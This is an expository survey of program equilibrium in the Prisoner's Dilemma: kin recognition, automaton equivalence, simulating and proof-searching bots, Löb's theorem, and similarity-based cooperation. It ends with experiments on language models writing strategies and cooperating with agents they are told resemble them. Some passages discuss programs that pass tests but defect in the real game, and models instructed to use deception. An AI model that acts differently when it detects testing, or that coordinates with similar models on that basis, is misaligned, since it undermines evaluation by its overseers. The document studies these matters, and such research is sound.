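In this model, every program has a family that consists of the program itself and its descendants, which are versions with idle instructions added. Nakayama makes three assumptions about families:

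1. A machine can decide whether a given program belongs to a given family.
2. A descendant never has a lower code number than its ancestor.
3. If two families have a member in common, one of them contains the other.

Two programs are kin if they have a common ancestor. In Nakayama's example with the idle instructions a and b, a program e followed by ab and the same program followed by ba are kin because both descend from e, although neither descends from the other.

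A machine can always decide whether two programs are kin. By the second assumption, a common ancestor can't have a higher number than either program, so the machine only has to check the numbers from 0 up to the lower of the two programs' numbers. By the first assumption, each check takes finitely many steps. Without this upper limit, the machine might search forever for an ancestor that doesn't exist.

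The third assumption ensures that kin of kin are also kin. Suppose x and y belong to one family, and y and z belong to another. Since y is in both, one family contains the other, and the larger family contains both x and z.

The recursion theorem provides a program x that cooperates with exactly its kin. Its kin compute the same function as x and have the same kin as x, so they are kin-recognising programs too. They earn 3 against each other, and an outsider earns at most 1 against any of them. The equilibrium is no longer strict, because a player can switch to another member of the family and still earn 3. But Nakayama proves that the family is evolutionarily stable as a group.

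Searching through all lower code numbers shows that the question is decidable, but it is impractical, because a language with 64 symbols has more than 10¹⁸⁰ texts of 100 symbols. In the example with a and b, a program can instead remove the idle endings from both texts and compare what is left. It could remove extra spaces in the same way, so two players who had added different numbers of spaces would still cooperate.

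### What kin recognition misses

A kin-recognising program x fails to recognise infinitely many of the programs that are functionally equivalent to it. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could add them to its test, which would then decide functional equivalence with x, and Rice's theorem rules that out. The missed programs include those with idle instructions that the test doesn't allow for and those that recognise the same family by a different method. They cooperate with x and its kin, which defect against them.

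Two kin-recognising programs also defect against each other if they have no common ancestor. Nakayama considers a program that would cooperate with every kin-recognising program, and argues that Rice's theorem makes such a program impossible. The conclusion is right, but the theorem doesn't apply directly, because whether a program is kin-recognising doesn't depend only on the function it computes. If x is a kin-recognising program, an equivalent program that x fails to recognise computes the same function as x but defects against its own text, so it isn't kin-recognising.

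The halting problem gives a better argument. Suppose a program first runs another program g on an input i, and then cooperates with exactly its own kin. This program is kin-recognising if g halts on i, and otherwise it never returns an action. A machine that could identify every kin-recognising program could therefore solve the halting problem, which no machine can do.

Nakayama also concludes that kin recognition is one of the largest extensions of self-recognition that logic allows. This seems too strong, since a programmer could extend recognition to more programs, for example by standardising variable names before comparing texts.

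### Comparing finite automata

Functional equivalence is decidable for simple enough players, such as finite automata. Two automata with m and n states play the same strategy if they make the same move after every sequence of up to m + n − 2 moves by the opponent.

We can put the states of both machines in one list and group them by partition refinement, which also finds the smallest machine for a strategy. After k passes, two states are in different groups exactly when some sequence of up to k opponent moves leads from them to different actions.

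If all the states have the same action, the machines are equivalent. Otherwise the number of groups starts at two or more and can't exceed m + n, so at most m + n − 2 passes split a group. If no sequence of length m + n − 2 distinguishes the two initial states, longer sequences don't either.

For two machines with two states each, the limit is two moves. The machines in the next table all start by cooperating, continue to cooperate until the opponent defects, and then move to a defecting state. They differ only in how they leave that state:

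- Tit for Tat leaves it when the opponent cooperates.
- Grim Trigger never leaves it.
- Win-Stay, Lose-Shift leaves it when the opponent defects.
- Punish Once always leaves it after one round.

| Opponent's moves so far | Tit for Tat | Grim Trigger | Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Punish Once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C | C | C | C |
| C | C | C | C | C |
| D | D | D | D | D |
| C, C | C | C | C | C |
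| C, D | D | D | D | D |
| D, C | C | D | D | C |
| D, D | D | D | C | C |

The first five rows are the same for all four machines, but the last two distinguish every pair. A limit of one move would therefore be too low.

Someone who could only watch the machines play would need four matches of three rounds, one for each row with two moves. Each match would have to start with a fresh copy of the machine. Once Grim Trigger starts to defect, for example, an observer can't learn from the rest of that match how it plays from its initial state.

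This method becomes slow as the machines grow. For two machines with 16 states each, the limit is 30 moves, and there are more than a billion sequences of that length. If the machines' tables are available, a program can instead follow both machines at once and record which pairs of states they reach together. There are at most 16 × 16 = 256 pairs, and the machines are equivalent if their actions match in every pair they reach. The four-state version of Tit for Tat that tracks odd and even rounds reaches only four pairs with the two-state version, and their actions match in all four.

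The argument that ruled out a test for programs doesn't apply to finite automata that see only the opponent's moves. Program e ran the test on itself and then did the opposite, but these automata can't run the test.

### Programs without loops

A program without loops always halts because it runs each instruction at most once. If it plays a fixed number of rounds, we could compare it with another program by trying every history, but in a long game there are far too many histories to try.

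Probably no method is fast in every case, because the problem is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a machine can check quickly. Here, the proof is a history after which the two programs make different moves. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in coNP.

The difficulty comes from conditions that may be impossible to satisfy. The following program chooses a move for round 3, where m1 and m2 are the opponent's moves in the first two rounds.

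```
if (m1 = C or m2 = C) and (m1 = D or m2 = C)
   and (m1 = C or m2 = D) and (m1 = D or m2 = D): return D
return C
```

Each of the four possible histories makes one of the brackets false, so the program always cooperates and is equivalent to "return C". If we delete the last bracket, the program defects against an opponent who has cooperated twice. In the same way, we can turn any logical formula into a program that defects exactly when the formula is true. This program is equivalent to "return C" only if no history makes the formula true, and deciding whether this holds is a standard coNP-complete problem.

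The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that testing whether such a formula can be true takes exponential time in the hardest cases. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026, Anthropic in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The hardest of these comparisons therefore take less than exponential time in the length of the programs. The problem is still coNP-complete, so it has a polynomial-time solution only if P = NP.

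### Recognising an opponent after 56 moves

A player who sees only moves has to judge the opponent from a single match. James Graaskamp's entry in Axelrod's first tournament tried to do this. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* notes that every entry, including Graaskamp's, also played a copy of itself.

The Axelrod library, an open-source collection of strategies, quotes Axelrod's description of the program. The program plays Tit for Tat for 50 moves, defects on move 51, and plays Tit for Tat for five more. It then checks what kind of opponent it has. If the opponent seems to play at random, it defects from then on. If the opponent seems to be Tit for Tat, a program called Analogy, or a copy of itself, it plays Tit for Tat. Otherwise it defects at random once every 5 to 15 moves to try to avoid detection.

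The defection on move 51 is useful because many different opponents will have only cooperated until then, and it separates three of them.

| Opponent | Opponent's moves 51–56 | Graaskamp's moves 51–56 |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | C C C C C C | D C C C C C |
| Tit for Tat | C D C D C D | D C D C D C |
| Its twin | D D D D D D | D D D D D D |

But the program loses points by getting this information. Twins both defect on move 51, and because they go on playing Tit for Tat after recognising each other, they never cooperate again. With our usual payoffs, each earns 50 × 3 + 150 × 1 = 300 in a match of 200 rounds, half of what they would have earned by always cooperating. Against Tit for Tat, the program gets stuck in alternating defections and earns 450. It finished ninth in the tournament.

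Nobody knows how the program tested for its twin, since only a report of the first tournament survives. The version in the Axelrod library checks whether both players have made the same moves throughout, though according to its documentation this is unlikely to be the original method. A program that cooperated for 50 rounds and then always defected would pass this test without being functionally equivalent.

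### Fingerprints

Daniel Ashlock and Eun-Youn Kim developed fingerprinting, a more systematic way to compare strategies by their play. The strategy plays against an opponent that cooperates with probability α, defects with probability β, and otherwise copies the strategy's last move. The fingerprint is the strategy's long-run average payoff as a function of α and β.

To calculate Tit for Tat's fingerprint, let c be the share of rounds in which the opponent cooperates. When the opponent copies Tit for Tat's last move, it repeats its own move from two rounds earlier. So c = α + (1 − α − β)c, which gives c = α/(α + β). Tit for Tat cooperates equally often. In our Prisoner's Dilemma, a player loses 1 by cooperating and gains 3 when the opponent cooperates, so Tit for Tat's average payoff is 1 − c + 3c = 1 + 2c.

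| Strategy | Fingerprint | Payoff when α = β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | 3 − 3β | 2.4 |
| Tit for Tat | 1 + 2α/(α + β) | 2.0 |
| Always Defect | 1 + 3α | 1.6 |
| Grim Trigger | 1 + 3α | 1.6 |

Functionally equivalent programs always have the same fingerprint, so a difference between two fingerprints proves that the strategies differ. But different strategies can share a fingerprint. If β is above zero, the opponent eventually defects, and Grim Trigger then defects forever. Its initial cooperation doesn't affect a long-run average, so it has the same fingerprint as Always Defect.

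### Handshakes that evolved

Graaskamp designed a recognition test by hand, but such tests can also evolve. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) simulated pairs of 164 strategies competing in populations of 2 to 14 players. In each step, every player plays 200 rounds against every other player. One player then reproduces, with a probability proportional to its total payoff, and its offspring replaces a player chosen at random. This continues until only one strategy is left. Knight and colleagues ran the process 1,000 times from each starting population for each pair of strategies.

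Three of the strategies were finite automata trained with an evolutionary algorithm. The training rewarded automata for taking over a population in which they began with half the places. Two of them, TF1 and TF2, developed a handshake, an opening sequence of moves that identifies players of the same type. TF1 opens with C, C, D and then cooperates if the opponent has played the same opening. Two copies of TF2 open with C, D, D and then cooperate. The third, TF3, developed no handshake.

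The next table shows how often a strategy that began with 13 of the 14 places eliminated a single invader, averaged over all the other strategies. If both strategies always earned the same, this would happen in 13/14 of cases, or about 92.9%.

| Strategy | Handshake | Invader eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Strategy | C, D (designed by hand) | 99.84% |
| TF1 | C, C, D (evolved) | 99.73% |
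| TF2 | C, D, D (evolved) | 99.49% |
| Grim Trigger | None | 95.92% |
| TF3 | None | 95.89% |

An invader took over about 0.3% of the time against TF1 and about 4% against Grim Trigger. The handshake makes two copies of TF1 defect together once, which loses each of them only 2 points out of a possible 600. A handshake is less useful to an invader, which at first has no players of its own type to cooperate with. None of the three strategies with handshakes in the table was among the 16 best invaders in populations of 14.

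A handshake works for any padded copy, because it depends only on moves. It also admits some strategies that aren't equivalent. Fortress3 and Fortress4, for example, have handshakes similar to TF2's and cooperate with it. An imitator would gain little from copying TF1's opening and then defecting, because TF1 defects in response.

Knight and colleagues conclude that the training objective caused the handshakes, since strategies trained to maximise their payoffs don't seem to have them. But TF3, which has no handshake, had the same objective as TF1 and TF2. It had half as many states, a smaller training population and a 1% error rate during training, so we can't tell from the experiment which of these differences prevented a handshake. Errors seem a plausible explanation. With a 1% chance of error per move, about 6% of matches would have at least one error in the six moves of a three-round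 handshake.

### Undetectable deviations

TF1 can punish an imitator because more rounds follow. In a single-round game, a program has to rely on what it learns about its opponent beforehand. Duclaux and colleagues proved that some kinds of information are useless for this purpose.

In their model, a program may receive only partial information about its opponent. A player has undetectable deviations if, for every program they might submit, every input it might receive and every action, they could instead submit a program that gives the opponent's program the same information and plays that action on that input.

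If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure-strategy equilibria of the program game have exactly the same outcomes as the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. If two programs cooperated in equilibrium, player 1 could switch to a program that defected but looked the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program would still cooperate, so player 1 would earn 4 instead of 3. Two programs that always defect remain an equilibrium.

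For example, suppose each program learns only the length of the opponent's text. A player can then replace a cooperative program of 400 symbols with "return D", padded to 400 symbols. The opponent's program cannot distinguish the two, even though they behave differently, because they have the same length.

If programs could instead learn which function the opponent computes, they could detect this kind of deviation, because a program that makes a different move on some input computes a different function. Reading the full text would also let them detect any deviation, since no two programs look the same. In general, every group of programs that look the same must contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four groups.

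Tests of an opponent's play give only part of this information. Suppose a program learns how its opponent would respond to a fixed set of texts. If the set doesn't include the text the opponent will face in the game, a player can submit a program that cooperates in every test and defects in the game. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing can deter this only if a program can't distinguish test inputs from those in the real game.

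## Programs that respond to what the other will do

In a single round of the program game, the opponent's program affects the payoffs only through the move it makes when it receives the player's own text. A program could therefore respond to that move instead of comparing texts or whole functions. Functionally equivalent opponents all make the same move, so an extra space or a different programming language would no longer prevent cooperation.

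Predicting the opponent's move is difficult because it may depend on the program's own move. Two programs that simulate each other never finish, so Howard compared program texts instead. Researchers have since found several other ways to avoid this regress.

### Simulating the opponent

A program can safely simulate its opponent if, with a small probability ε chosen by the programmer, it cooperates without running the simulation, as Oesterheld proposed in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018).

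```
program g, input: opponent's text o
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise: run o on the text of g and return its move
```

Suppose both players submit g with ε = 0.1. Player 1's copy has a 10% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs player 2's copy, which also has a 10% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs player 1's copy again, and so on. The chance that this chain is longer than n programs is 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. When a copy cooperates without running a simulation, every copy before it in the chain also returns cooperation. Both players therefore cooperate with probability 1.

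The chain contains an average of 1/ε programs, including the one that starts it, or ten programs when ε = 0.1. To see why, let L be this average. The chain continues past the first program with probability 1 − ε, and the rest of the chain then has the same average length as the whole, so L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε.

To see when two copies form an equilibrium, suppose an opponent cooperates with g with probability p. Then g cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, so the opponent earns on average

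1 − p + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with p, so the opponent does best by always cooperating and earns 3. If ε is 2/3, the opponent earns 3 whatever p is. If ε is above 2/3, g cooperates so often regardless of what its opponent does that the opponent earns more by defecting. Two copies of g are therefore in equilibrium if ε is above zero and at most 2/3.

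A smaller ε gives better protection against defectors but makes the simulations longer.

| ε | Average chain between two copies | "return D" earns against g | g earns against "return D" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

Oesterheld compares g to Tit for Tat. The last program in the chain cooperates, as Tit for Tat does in the first round, and each earlier program copies the move of the program it ran. The same method turns other strategies for repeated games into programs that play a single round.

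Program g uses only its opponent's move against g, so it treats functionally equivalent opponents alike. (For programs that make random choices, equivalence means having the same output probabilities on every input.) A program that always halts could do this only by making the same move against everyone, but g can vary its move because it doesn't always halt. Against an opponent that runs forever, g also runs forever with probability 1 − ε, so the game needs a rule for that case.

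### Simulation with more players

The programs are less likely to halt when there is a third player. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each run then starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the number of simulations tends to grow. The probability q that the process ever ends satisfies q = 0.1 + 0.9q², and the relevant solution is 1/9.

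In a three-player game, simulating one of the other two players at random isn't always enough to identify whom to punish. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, each player earns 6 if all cooperate, but player 2 earns 11 by defecting alone. Player 3 can respond by defecting too, and player 1 can transfer 3 points from player 2 to player 3 or the reverse. If both punish player 2, the defection earns only 5. But if player 1's program simulates player 2 and finds a defection, the simulation doesn't show whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

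Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers that all the programs share. Each program uses the sequence to decide at the start how many levels of simulation to run. It then passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so they run fewer levels and the process must end. A program can simulate every player's program and respond to a whole simulated history instead of one move. With these programs, the players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each of them more than their threat point.

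Without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, and we don't yet know exactly which ones it can support. A similar positive theorem holds for games in which each action adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff. Our Prisoner's Dilemma is one of these games, since cooperating adds 3 to the opponent's payoff and defecting adds 1 to the player's own.

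Cooper and colleagues say that an advantage of simulation is that it treats programs that act the same equally, but their version with shared random numbers seems to have an exception. Players also have private random numbers, and if a simulated program reads one, the simulation returns a special mark instead of a move, so that others can punish the program for randomising privately. The mark depends only on whether the program reads a private number because, by Rice's theorem, no program can always determine whether that number affects the result. Others might therefore punish a program that reads a private number, ignores it and cooperates, even though it is equivalent to "return C".

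### Searching for a proof

Barasz and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Since programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers, statements such as "program o cooperates with program d" and "this statement has a proof" can be written in Peano arithmetic.

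Critch limited the search to proofs of at most k symbols so that the program always halts. Later papers call this version DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

```
program d, input: opponent's text o
    search for a proof of at most k symbols that o cooperates with d
    if the search finds one: return C
    otherwise: return D
```

If the axioms prove only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it never earns 0. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other when k is large enough. One might expect both proof searches to fail, since each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as Critch had.

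### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose the axioms prove that a statement S is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove S itself.

Löb's theorem implies that consistent axioms can't prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if it has a proof. This is surprising because it seems safe to assume. For example, if the axioms could prove that "0 = 1" is true if it has a proof, then by Löb's theorem they would prove "0 = 1" and be inconsistent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that such axioms can't prove their own consistency.

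The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, much as a program can use its own text. L is the sentence "If L has a proof, then S is true."

1. Suppose L has a proof. The axioms can check that proof, so they also prove that L has a proof. Together with L, this gives a proof of S.
2. So if L has a proof, S has one too. By assumption, S is then true.
3. We have now shown that if L has a proof, then S is true. This is exactly what L states, so we have proved L.
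4. Since L has a proof, S is true.

The axioms can carry out all of these steps, so they prove S.

Setting aside the limit on proof length for now, let S be the statement that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. If S has a proof, each copy finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and S is true. This implication can itself be proved from the axioms by tracing through DupocBot's instructions. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable, so both copies find the proofs they are searching for and cooperate.

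With a length limit, the proof must also be short enough to find. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that takes proof length into account. It shows that two programs, even with different texts and limits, cooperate if their limits are large enough and each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof. Two copies of DupocBot are also in equilibrium, because each player earns 3 and an opponent that defects against DupocBot earns at most 1.

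Levine lists the size of the necessary limit as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have checked the cooperation result in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They note that running these searches would be impractical, so they work out what the programs do by reasoning about them. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network.

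### Cooperators without a short proof

Without a length limit, a search for proofs would treat equivalent opponents alike. Whenever an opponent cooperates, a record of its computation can serve as a proof that it does, so the search would succeed against exactly the opponents that cooperate. But it would run forever against the others.

DupocBot always halts, so it must treat some equivalent opponents differently. The simplest example is "return C" with more than k idle lines added. Any proof about the padded program has to include its text, and so is longer than k symbols. DupocBot therefore defects against the padded program, although it cooperates with "return C" itself if k is large enough. Critch deals with this by raising the limit on proof length for longer opponents.

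The next program, which adapts a construction from Duclaux and colleagues, defeats that solution too.

```
program e, input: opponent's text o
    search for a proof of at most k symbols that e cooperates with d
    if the search finds one: return D
    return C
```

If the search succeeded, e would defect against every opponent, including d, and the axioms would have proved a false statement. Since they prove only true ones, the search fails and e always cooperates. So e is functionally equivalent to "return C", and its first two lines have no effect on what it returns. But DupocBot looks for the same proof, also fails to find it, and therefore defects. Against DupocBot, "return C" earns 3 and e earns 0. If DupocBot raises its limit for longer opponents, the programmer can give e the same higher limit.

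Problems similar to the one with program e also occur with more ordinary opponents. Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that defects against one particular text and cooperates with everything else. It checks for that text by searching for a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent matches it. This search fails against DupocBot, so the program cooperates. To discover this, DupocBot has to prove, also in at most k symbols, that the search fails. A proof exists from the axioms, but nobody knows whether one fits within the limit. If one does, both programs cooperate; otherwise, DupocBot defects and earns 4.

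### Finding moves that fit together

Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge have each player submit a program that states conditions for its actions. These conditions can refer to what the other players do in the same round or later. The programs avoid regress in a different way, because they don't run or prove anything about each other. An outcome is coherent if it meets each player's condition for the action that player takes. Checking this is a form of model checking, a standard method for testing whether a system has a given property.

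Here are three examples for a single round.

| Player 1 cooperates exactly when | Player 2 cooperates exactly when | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 cooperates | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Player 2 cooperates | Player 1 defects | None |

Logically equivalent conditions always give the same coherent outcomes. Player 2 could write "player 1 does not defect" instead of "player 1 cooperates" without changing the outcomes. This is possible because the language of conditions is much simpler than a general programming language, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

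The disadvantage is that conditions don't always determine what happens. In the second example, both outcomes are coherent, and the definition doesn't use the players' payoffs. There is exactly one coherent outcome if no decision depends on itself, directly or through other decisions. This is true, for example, in a repeated game where the conditions refer only to earlier rounds.

Checking whether a given outcome is coherent is easy, but deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete. NP is the counterpart of coNP, with short proofs for "yes" answers instead of "no" answers.

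The proof turns any logical formula into a game. Each variable becomes a player who may choose either action, and the choice makes the variable true or false. An additional player defects exactly when the formula is false and that player itself cooperates. If the formula is false, this player would have to defect exactly when it cooperates, which is impossible. If the formula is true, the player cooperates. So a coherent outcome exists exactly when some choice of actions makes the formula true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a standard NP-complete problem.

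### Do differently built programs cooperate?

A program that responds to behaviour should also be able to cooperate with programs that use a different method. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* shows that DupocBot and the simulating program g cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that g cooperates with DupocBot, DupocBot finds it and cooperates. Then g cooperates too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. The axioms therefore prove that the statement "g cooperates with DupocBot" is true if it has a proof. By Löb's theorem, they also prove the statement itself, so both programs cooperate.

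Two other programs in the same paper also search for proofs. One of them, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. Against g, this proof doesn't require Löb's theorem, because the implication follows directly from g's instructions.

The other, PrudentBot, is designed to exploit unconditional cooperators. DupocBot earns only 3 against "return C", although it could safely earn 4 by defecting. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against "return D". To prove that DupocBot defects against "return D", PrudentBot has to prove that DupocBot's search fails. This requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, so PrudentBot adds that assumption for its second proof.

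Since g cooperates with "return D" with probability ε, PrudentBot must allow for some chance of this if it is to cooperate with g. The version in the paper requires the opponent to defect against "return D" with at least a chosen probability. If ε is 0.1, g defects against "return D" with probability 0.9. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with g if the required probability is 0.9 or less, but defects if it is 0.95.

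With suitable settings, any two of these four programs cooperate and form an equilibrium. This is a considerable improvement on self-recognising programs, because players don't have to agree on a text or even on a method. However, the proofs don't account for length limits, so they don't show how large a limit each pair would need in practice.

### DupocBot and CupodBot

Some programs that respond to behaviour still fail to cooperate with each other. CupodBot, whose name stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection", searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that its opponent defects against it. It defects if it finds one and otherwise cooperates. The outcome of CupodBot against DupocBot was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues proved that, in their proof system, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every k.

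Their argument relies on swapping C (cooperate) and D (defect). DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping the two letters throughout such a proof turns each program into the other and gives an equally long proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot searches for. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, so both proofs would have false conclusions. Both searches therefore fail, and each program makes its default move.

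This argument requires a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. In the system used here, the axioms define C and D as 0 and 1 in an unspecified order. If they instead set C to 0 and D to 1, swapping the letters might not give a valid proof of the same length, so the outcome could differ.

The next table shows what the program in each row earns against the program in each column when k is large.

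| | return C | return D | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| return D | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DupocBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| CupodBot | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two copies of CupodBot both defect, even though CupodBot cooperates by default. The same argument shows that two copies of DupocBot, which defects by default, both cooperate. Both outcomes were coherent in the model-checking example where each player cooperates exactly when the other does. Here, the outcome depends on which statement the programs try to prove.

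Duclaux and colleagues also computed the equilibria among eight programs, including these four. Their payoffs are all 1 lower than ours, which doesn't affect the results. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both players choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. They then simulated populations in which more successful programs spread, and every population ended up cooperating fully. In most of them, DupocBot coexisted with "return C" and a program that cooperates if its opponent cooperates with "return C". These programs earn the same against each other, but defectors could exploit "return C" if it became common enough, much as they exploit Always Cooperate after it drifts into a population of Tit for Tat.

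### Language models that read and write programs

Programs that analyse other programs have been hard to write in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each entry received its opponent's code. Analysing the code proved so unreliable that the most successful entries ignored it. The organisers of a second tournament in 2014 provided a ready-made tool for simulating opponents. In the 2026 paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, which a language model then interprets.

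Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models can predict what a program will do. They gave the models 239 strategies from the Axelrod library and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also scrambled all the names in the programs and removed the comments, which changes the text of the programs but not the function each one computes.

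A model that responded only to a program's function would do equally well on both versions. OpenAI's o4-mini came close, with 87.6% correct on the original programs and 84.2% on the scrambled ones. Qwen 2.5 Coder fell from 68.5% to 49.8% when it answered without reasoning step by step, but only from 83.0% to 75.9% when it reasoned first. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The test covers only one very simple opponent.

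In another of their experiments, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They did this ten times in a row, each time able to see their opponent's previous program. Some copies had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and others to use deception where it helped.

The first programs made the most use of the opponent's code. After that, the models mostly read the code themselves between games and wrote simpler programs that responded to the opponent's moves, often variants of Tit for Tat. The models still reacted to what they had read, since only about 10% of the later programs showed no response to the opponent's previous program. This suggests that when players can revise their programs, much of the analysis can happen outside the programs. The result is less informative about a single round, where a program has no history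 to respond to and players can't revise their programs.

### Seeing only a measure of difference

Players can also cooperate with much less information. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each program receives only a number that indicates how much it differs from its opponent. In one example, which uses our payoffs, each player chooses a threshold, and the player's program cooperates if the number is no higher than that threshold. The number is the difference between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program.

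If both thresholds are 1, the programs always cooperate, because the difference is zero and the error is at most 1. Now suppose player 1 lowers their threshold to 0.8. The difference is now 0.2, so player 1's program cooperates only if its error is at most 0.6, which happens 60% of the time. Player 2's program cooperates if its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Player 1 now earns 1 − 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 2.8 on average, which is less than the 3 they earned before. Neither player can gain by switching from 1 to any other threshold, so the players are in equilibrium. They are also in equilibrium if both thresholds are zero or less, and then the programs always defect.

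These programs avoid a regress because the number is based on the difference between the players' thresholds, not their moves. Whether the programs treat equivalent opponents alike depends on how that difference is measured. Comparing thresholds ignores all other details of the text, but counting the symbols that differ would not.

With a suitable measure, the players can reach any outcome that gives each of them more than their threat point, including very unequal ones. The paper also shows that if the measure meets some natural conditions, such as never rating a copy as more different than another program, the best equilibrium in a game like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff.

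The paper then tests the idea on neural networks in a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both fully defect. The difference between two networks is measured as the average distance between their outputs on random inputs, plus some error. If two networks compute the same function, the measured difference would therefore be only the error, even if their internal settings differed.

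The researchers first trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random networks. They then trained two such networks in turn, each to do as well as possible against the other. The networks cooperated less after this second stage than before it, but in 26 of 28 runs they still cooperated partially at the end, and the average payoff over all runs was about −2.77. So cooperation can survive when each network is trained to increase its own payoff. In 26 runs without the first stage, however, the networks generally ended up defecting.

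Duclaux and colleagues compared a behavioural signal with a textual one in a version of their model where programs receive only probabilities for which of the eight programs they face. The behavioural signal reflects how often two programs make different moves, and the textual signal reflects how different their code is. Full cooperation became possible once the signal removed enough of the uncertainty about the opponent. For programs that cooperated if the probability of facing a suitable opponent was at least 50%, the behavioural signal had to remove 14% of the uncertainty, while the textual signal had to remove only 7%.

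This doesn't show that similar text is generally a better guide than similar behaviour. The players could choose only from eight fixed programs, so nobody could submit a defector whose text closely resembled a cooperator's. If players can write their own programs, a measure of textual similarity seems much easier to exploit.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told language models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models almost always defected in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a similarity score, six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.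 Each score had only ten trials, so small differences mean little.

Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. With our payoffs, a player who believes this expects to earn 3s by cooperating, where s is the score as a fraction. Most of these models assumed the other player would otherwise defect. Defecting then earns 1, so cooperation looks better when s is above 1/3. A few assumed the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice. Defecting then earns s + 4(1 − s) on average, so cooperation looks better only when s is above 2/3.

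However, three of the models cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude models responded to scores that were random noise. The models also tended to rate themselves as highly similar to another model when they judged its reasoning. These results make it doubtful that their cooperation tracks how similar they really are.

This experiment also differs from the threshold game, where a player who lowers their threshold changes the number that the opponent's program receives and so makes the opponent more likely to defect. The language models received a fixed score before they chose, and their choice couldn't change it or affect the other player's move. Defecting therefore still earned more whatever the other player did, and GPT 5.4 mini tended to defect for this reason even when the score was 100%.

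## Twins and predictors: what two deciders must share

Some of the language models in the similarity experiment cooperated because they expected the other player to make the same choice. Philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether this is a good reason to cooperate.

### The twin argument

Suppose a player in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma knows that the other player reasons in exactly the same way. Howard cites two well-known discussions of this case, in Anatol Rapoport's *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966) and in Douglas Hofstadter's *Scientific American* column (1983). Rapoport and Hofstadter argue that the player should cooperate, because both players will reach the same conclusion and so will either both cooperate and earn 3 each, or both defect and earn 1 each.

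The counterargument is that the players decide separately, so neither choice affects the other, and defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each view still has committed supporters, although the discussion has become much more sophisticated.

"Reasons in exactly the same way" could mean that the players run the same program text, take the same steps, compute the same function, or only give the same answer to this problem. An atom-by-atom copy would do all four, but *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, argues that only the decision processes need to match. It suggests that people find cooperation with such a copy more intuitive partly because they sympathise with it.

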